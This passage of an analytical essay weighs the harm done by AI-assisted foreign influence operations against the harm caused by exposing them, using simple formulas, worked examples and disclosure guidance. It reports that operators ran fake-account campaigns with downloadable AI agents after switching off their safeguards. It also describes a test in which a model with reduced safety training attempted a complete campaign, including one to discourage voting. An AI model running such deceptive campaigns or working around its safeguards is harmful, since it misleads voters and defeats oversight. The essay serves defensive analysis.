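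Thomas Rid is less cautious. He told Lawfare that so many Chinese, Iranian and Russian groups run influence operations because of a collective fear of such operations, which he described as a feedback loop. If he is right, alarm increases both the number of operations and the distrust they cause.

Goldstein and colleagues also belong to a third camp, which counts both kinds of harm. They wrote that an operation can work through its content or by eroding trust, and that even an operation that investigators catch can make people suspicious of genuine sources. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), co-author Renée DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but still treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

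Chatbots now out-argue champion debaters, so Simon and Altay's evidence that AI played a small role in 2024 is a weak guide to 2028. But most of their reasons for doubt don't depend on how well AI can argue. Voters have long-standing loyalties, and a foreign operator with a better chatbot still has to compete with many others for their attention. Candidates and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, and an analysis of 40 field experiments that Simon and Altay cite estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on general election choices at zero.

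### A simple model

Two formulas make it easier to see where the positions differ.

> Direct harm = people reached × average shift in opinion
>
> Exposure harm = chance of exposure × (people who hear of it × average loss of trust + political costs − harm that exposure prevents)

Political costs include harms such as a badly written speech law. They exclude sanctions and lost contracts for a guilty sponsor, which usually benefit everyone else. The prevented harm is inside the brackets because an operation has to be exposed before exposure can prevent any harm.

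The number of people who hear about an operation can include many whom it never targeted. When Meta removed dozens of Iranian accounts that had posed as Americans, Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026) reported the removal to readers in Greece. Most of them can't vote in American elections, so a defender worried about those elections should leave them out of the count. The average loss of trust can also be negative, meaning that trust rises. Simon and Altay cite research in which alarmist coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in printed news.

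Suppose investigators have exposed an operation, so the chance of exposure is 1. This example leaves out political costs and prevented harm, and its figures are invented, apart from the two persuasion effects. If five million people hear about the exposure and the share of them who trust the election falls by half a percentage point, 25,000 fewer people trust it.

To change as many opinions, the operation would have to move 2.5 million people by 1 point, the estimated effect of eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot. It would need to reach about 119,000 people if it could give them the kind of open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points.

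The comparison therefore depends heavily on the operation's size. The median deceptive network of 2020 reached about 36,000 Facebook users. A shift of 1 percentage point among them would have changed 360 minds, and the news in this example would have affected about 70 times as many people. Rally Forge reached 13.4 million, so the same shift would have changed 134,000 minds, more than five times as many as the news. A full point is probably an overestimate in both cases, since most viewers of these networks saw only a few posts.

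### How much is trust worth?

The comparison assumes that one person losing trust in an election is as bad as an operation changing one person's vote. No experiment can settle whether that is true. Anyone who adds the two harms together has to decide how much weight to give each, and that decision can reverse the result of the comparison.

Suppose an operation shifts the vote among a million people by 1 percentage point, changing 10,000 votes, and its exposure then causes 25,000 people to lose trust. The exposure did more harm than the persuasion if one person's loss of trust counts for more than two-fifths as much as a changed vote. If it counts for only one-fifth as much, the exposure did as much harm as 5,000 changed votes, so the persuasion was worse.

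Someone who cares mainly about who wins will give lost trust little weight relative to changed opinions, because a slightly more suspicious citizen usually still votes the same way, while someone who fears that the losing side will reject the result will give it a lot. Defenders should state the weight they are using and check whether a different one would change their decision. They also need to choose a date for comparing the two effects. A fresh change of opinion counts fully on polling day, but much of it may have faded a few months later, and the loss of trust may have faded too.

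The chance of exposure matters most when defenders plan for operations they haven't yet found. If that chance is one in ten, the expected loss in the first example falls from 25,000 people to 2,500, and an operation that moved 250,000 people by 1 point would match that loss.

A threat model can't be built on exposure alone, because much of the harm that exposure prevents is future persuasion. To calculate the harm from exposure, a defender therefore has to estimate how many more people the operation would have reached and persuaded if it had not been exposed.

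### Harms that the formulas miss

Propaganda can change what people talk about without changing what they believe. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who measured this for Storm-1516. They studied 11 invented stories about purchases by President Zelensky or his wife, including a villa in Egypt and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

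The researchers used unusual words to track the stories. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before the Russians did, and it is hard to discuss that story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers compared the share of posts about Zelensky that contained such a word before and after each story appeared. In the week after a story's launch, an average of about 8% of the conversation about Zelensky on X concerned that story.

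This is a large effect for a fabricated story, but it is hard to estimate how much harm it did. A simple count of words includes posts that mocked or debunked the claim. Linvill and Warren also chose well-documented stories, which had probably spread further than most. Still, people who spend a week arguing about imaginary jewellery talk less about the war that week, and politicians may mistake the argument for public opinion. A fuller model would add a term for diverted attention, with a separate estimate of how much harm it causes.

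Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Anthropic found that operators had cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Even if these conversations changed nobody's opinion, they could endanger those contacts.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, September 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel have handed whole campaigns to AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks by themselves. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of them opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled the accounts with false posts, and coordinated their messages. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally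 stop a model from doing this.

According to *NYT*, the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, IntelEye used DeepSeek's model to run about 1,000 fake accounts that posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded the Tel Aviv company. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, denied that it runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research. He said it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' attempts to boost engagement with comments had not been very successful.

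People who start from persuasion can reasonably find these campaigns alarming, because software now does work that used to require an office full of people, and it will improve. People who start from exposure can point out that Frenkel and colleagues called the campaigns "crude" and that Sellek described poor results. These views are compatible, because the alarm is about what agents may soon do, while the criticisms describe what they had done by September.

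### What AI changes in each term

The clearest change is in cost, which appears in neither formula but affects how many operations there are. Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper text to attract new propagandists and help firms that work for hire. Anthropic's cases fit that prediction. Operators reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and one was building a course to teach his method to others. Judging by IntelEye's figures, though, text is probably no longer the main expense. If nine in ten purchased accounts don't work, an operator has to keep paying for new ones, even with AI.

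AI has raised the volume of propaganda much more than its reach. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report in *Cheap Tricks* that AI has made operations faster and larger, though researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly published far more after adopting AI without becoming more persuasive. Publishing more articles doesn't by itself attract more readers. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about a romance scam, in which targeted advertisements seem to have driven much of the engagement.

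Chatbots may let operators reach people without building an audience of their own. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an example. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably made with AI and had links to Russia. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its claims. A person who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention and may trust the answer more than a stranger's post. If this happens often, defenders should measure an operation's reach by including chatbot answers that repeat its claims.

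AI could do most to increase the average shift in opinion, if people talk to it. The shift may last. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss research in which evidence-based conversations with chatbots durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. That finding is only partly relevant to propaganda, because correcting a false belief with good evidence may have a more lasting effect than arguing for one side of a policy.

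An agent can attempt many conversations at once for very little money. At present, agents mostly leave comments of a sentence or two under other people's posts. Defenders should therefore watch for fake accounts moving from comments to long private conversations. A thousand accounts that each held one such conversation a day would reach 119,000 people in about four months. Software can keep sending requests, but the hard part is getting a different person to agree to talk each time, which this number assumes.

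AI's effect on the chance of exposure is harder to predict. Investigators often caught older operations by spotting copied and pasted text, but a language model can word every post differently. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has removed many of the repetitive patterns that exposed bot farms. It cites a study that found AI-written election disinformation indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases tested. This is weaker evidence that operations are harder to expose than it seems, because investigators rely on much more than prose. Anthropic could connect LKM Company's news sites through their shared hosting and the timing of their articles, however well Claude had written them.

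Downloadable models also hide operators' plans from AI companies, yet American officials and security researchers still traced the agent campaigns to their sponsors.

Even if AI makes each operation harder to find, the public may hear about more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten operations a year and investigators expose half. If AI makes operations cheaper and raises the total to 100, but cuts the chance of exposure to one in ten, exposures double from five to ten and undetected operations rise from five to 90. AI could therefore increase both the harm from persuasion and the harm from the public's reaction to exposed operations.

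### What defenders should measure and fund

A defender who starts from persuasion needs to know how many people saw an operation's material and whether their opinions were still changed weeks later. The defender also needs to test new models before propagandists use them. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a test that Anthropic introduced with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company took a version of the model with reduced safety training, gave it tools on simulated social media platforms, and tested whether it could run a complete campaign despite moderation and opposition from other users. One scenario was a campaign to discourage people from voting.

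Such a test can give an early warning that a model can manage every stage of a campaign. It can't measure how many people would read the posts, because the platform is simulated. The result should therefore inform estimates of what operators could attempt, but estimates of reach should be based on evidence from real platforms.

An operation's direct harm is its reach multiplied by its persuasive effect, so halving either reduces the harm equally. Reach looks easier to reduce. Platforms can remove fake accounts, editors can check whether a contributor exists, and chatbot companies can stop their chatbots from using anonymous videos as sources. Making people harder to persuade takes longer and could also make them less willing to believe true things. Funding the detection of AI-written text looks less worthwhile, because so many people now use AI to write ordinary posts.

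A defender who starts from exposure would instead need to know how many people heard about an operation, how large they now think its audience was, and whether they trust elections or the news less than before. Measuring this requires a survey that is already running when the story breaks. Researchers can't choose at random who hears a national news story, but they could show some respondents a report that includes the operation's view counts and others the same report without them. The defender would fund these surveys, along with work to estimate audiences quickly enough for the first news reports to include a figure.

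Goldstein and colleagues organised possible defences around four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that believes it. Their main examples include tighter rules for using models, proof that an account belongs to a person, and media literacy campaigns. None of these examples covers how to announce an operation, although they warned earlier in the paper that discovered campaigns could erode trust. Defenders who take that warning seriously need to plan how they announce an operation as well as how they remove it.

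Under either approach, the best investment is probably better data on who viewed an operation's posts. Calculating direct harm starts with this data, which also helps show how much of the public's reaction is excessive.

### When to publish

Investigators who have found an operation should compare publishing with the best private alternative. They can usually report the accounts to platforms and warn the people the operators have impersonated without telling the press. The benefit of publishing is only what it adds to these private steps. Persuasion that has already happened shouldn't count as harm prevented, although voters may still have a right to know about it.

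Publishing findings sometimes helps a lot. Anthropic found the account behind Radio Lengo Songo's scripts after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and the group's reporting helped Anthropic confirm who was involved. In other cases the direct benefit is small. When OpenAI described the fake accounts that had accused it of losing users' data, X appeared to have already suspended the ones OpenAI checked, so any benefit had to come from helping people recognise the next attempt.

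Applied to five common situations, the three approaches lead to different advice.

| Situation | Starting from persuasion | Starting from exposure | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found an audience, and the accounts are gone | Publish if the method is new | Warn platforms privately | Warn platforms now and include the view counts in the next routine report |
| Real people or news outlets are repeating a false claim | Publish everything at once | Correct the claim calmly | Correct the claim at once, and name the sponsor when the evidence is good enough |
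| A vote is days away, and the audience is unknown | Publish at once | Wait until after the vote | Remove the accounts and publish what voters can use, stating that the audience is unknown |
| Politicians are already calling genuine campaigners foreign agents | No special reason to publish | Publish the operation's size | Publish the operation's size and what links it does or doesn't have to the campaigners |
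| The sponsor is the investigator's own government or client | Publish if the operation could still persuade people | Silence may look attractive | Publish, and let an independent body decide on any delay |

Deciding whether to expose an operation is hardest just before a vote. An announcement could make people doubt the result because of an operation that hardly anyone saw, while silence could leave them unaware of one that reached many people. Investigators can justify waiting only if they have good evidence that the audience was small. If they don't know its size, they should tell voters which claims are false and which accounts are fake, and avoid guessing at the effect on the election.

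The Council on Foreign Relations wants AI companies to report influence operations more systematically, which would make individual cases seem less dramatic. If every company published all its cases twice a year, including the failures, readers could see that most had a small audience and would notice when one had a large one. A fixed schedule would also make it harder for a company to publish only the cases that suit it.

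The agent campaigns deserved prompt publication even if few people saw their posts, because platforms needed to know that agents could handle every stage of opening and running accounts. The coverage also shows how reporting can emphasize what is alarming. The New York Times headline called the campaigns the first of their kind, and readers learned that they were crude only further into the story.

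### Could this justify hiding operations?

Counting the harm from exposure could give officials an excuse for secrecy. In the formula, exposure harm is zero if the chance of exposure is zero, so an official who tried only to minimise exposure harm would hide everything.

Hiding an operation carries its own risks, including a leak. Suppose that publishing now would make 25,000 people lose trust in the election, as in the earlier example. If the story leaks later instead, it becomes a cover-up scandal that 20 million people hear about, and the share of them who trust the election falls by one percentage point, or 200,000 people. Hiding the operation then does more expected harm than publishing if the chance of a leak is greater than one in eight.

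But this argument is too weak to rely on, because it allows any secret that officials are confident they can keep. The formula also needs to count a loss of trust as harm only when it is unjustified, such as when people lose trust because they believe an operation with a hundred viewers decided the result.

Defenders who apply that rule have little reason left to keep an operation secret. If reporting the operation would mislead people about its size, the investigator can usually prevent this by publishing the size. Withholding the story would leave people just as ignorant. A short delay can still be justified, for example to protect a source or finish an audience estimate, but it should have a set end date.

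The exposure-centred view does not depend on secrecy. Simon and Altay want more measured claims about AI and better access to platform data for researchers, which would mean more disclosure.

The danger is greatest when the person deciding whether to expose an operation has something to hide. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the United States was interested in acquiring AI technology to run propaganda campaigns overseas. A government that runs such campaigns has an interest in treating its own embarrassment as harm to the public. The Pentagon's anti-vaccine posts show how badly this can turn out. Exposing them in 2021, three years before Reuters did, could have helped Filipinos decide whether to trust a vaccine. It would also have damaged trust in the United States, and much of that damage would have been deserved.
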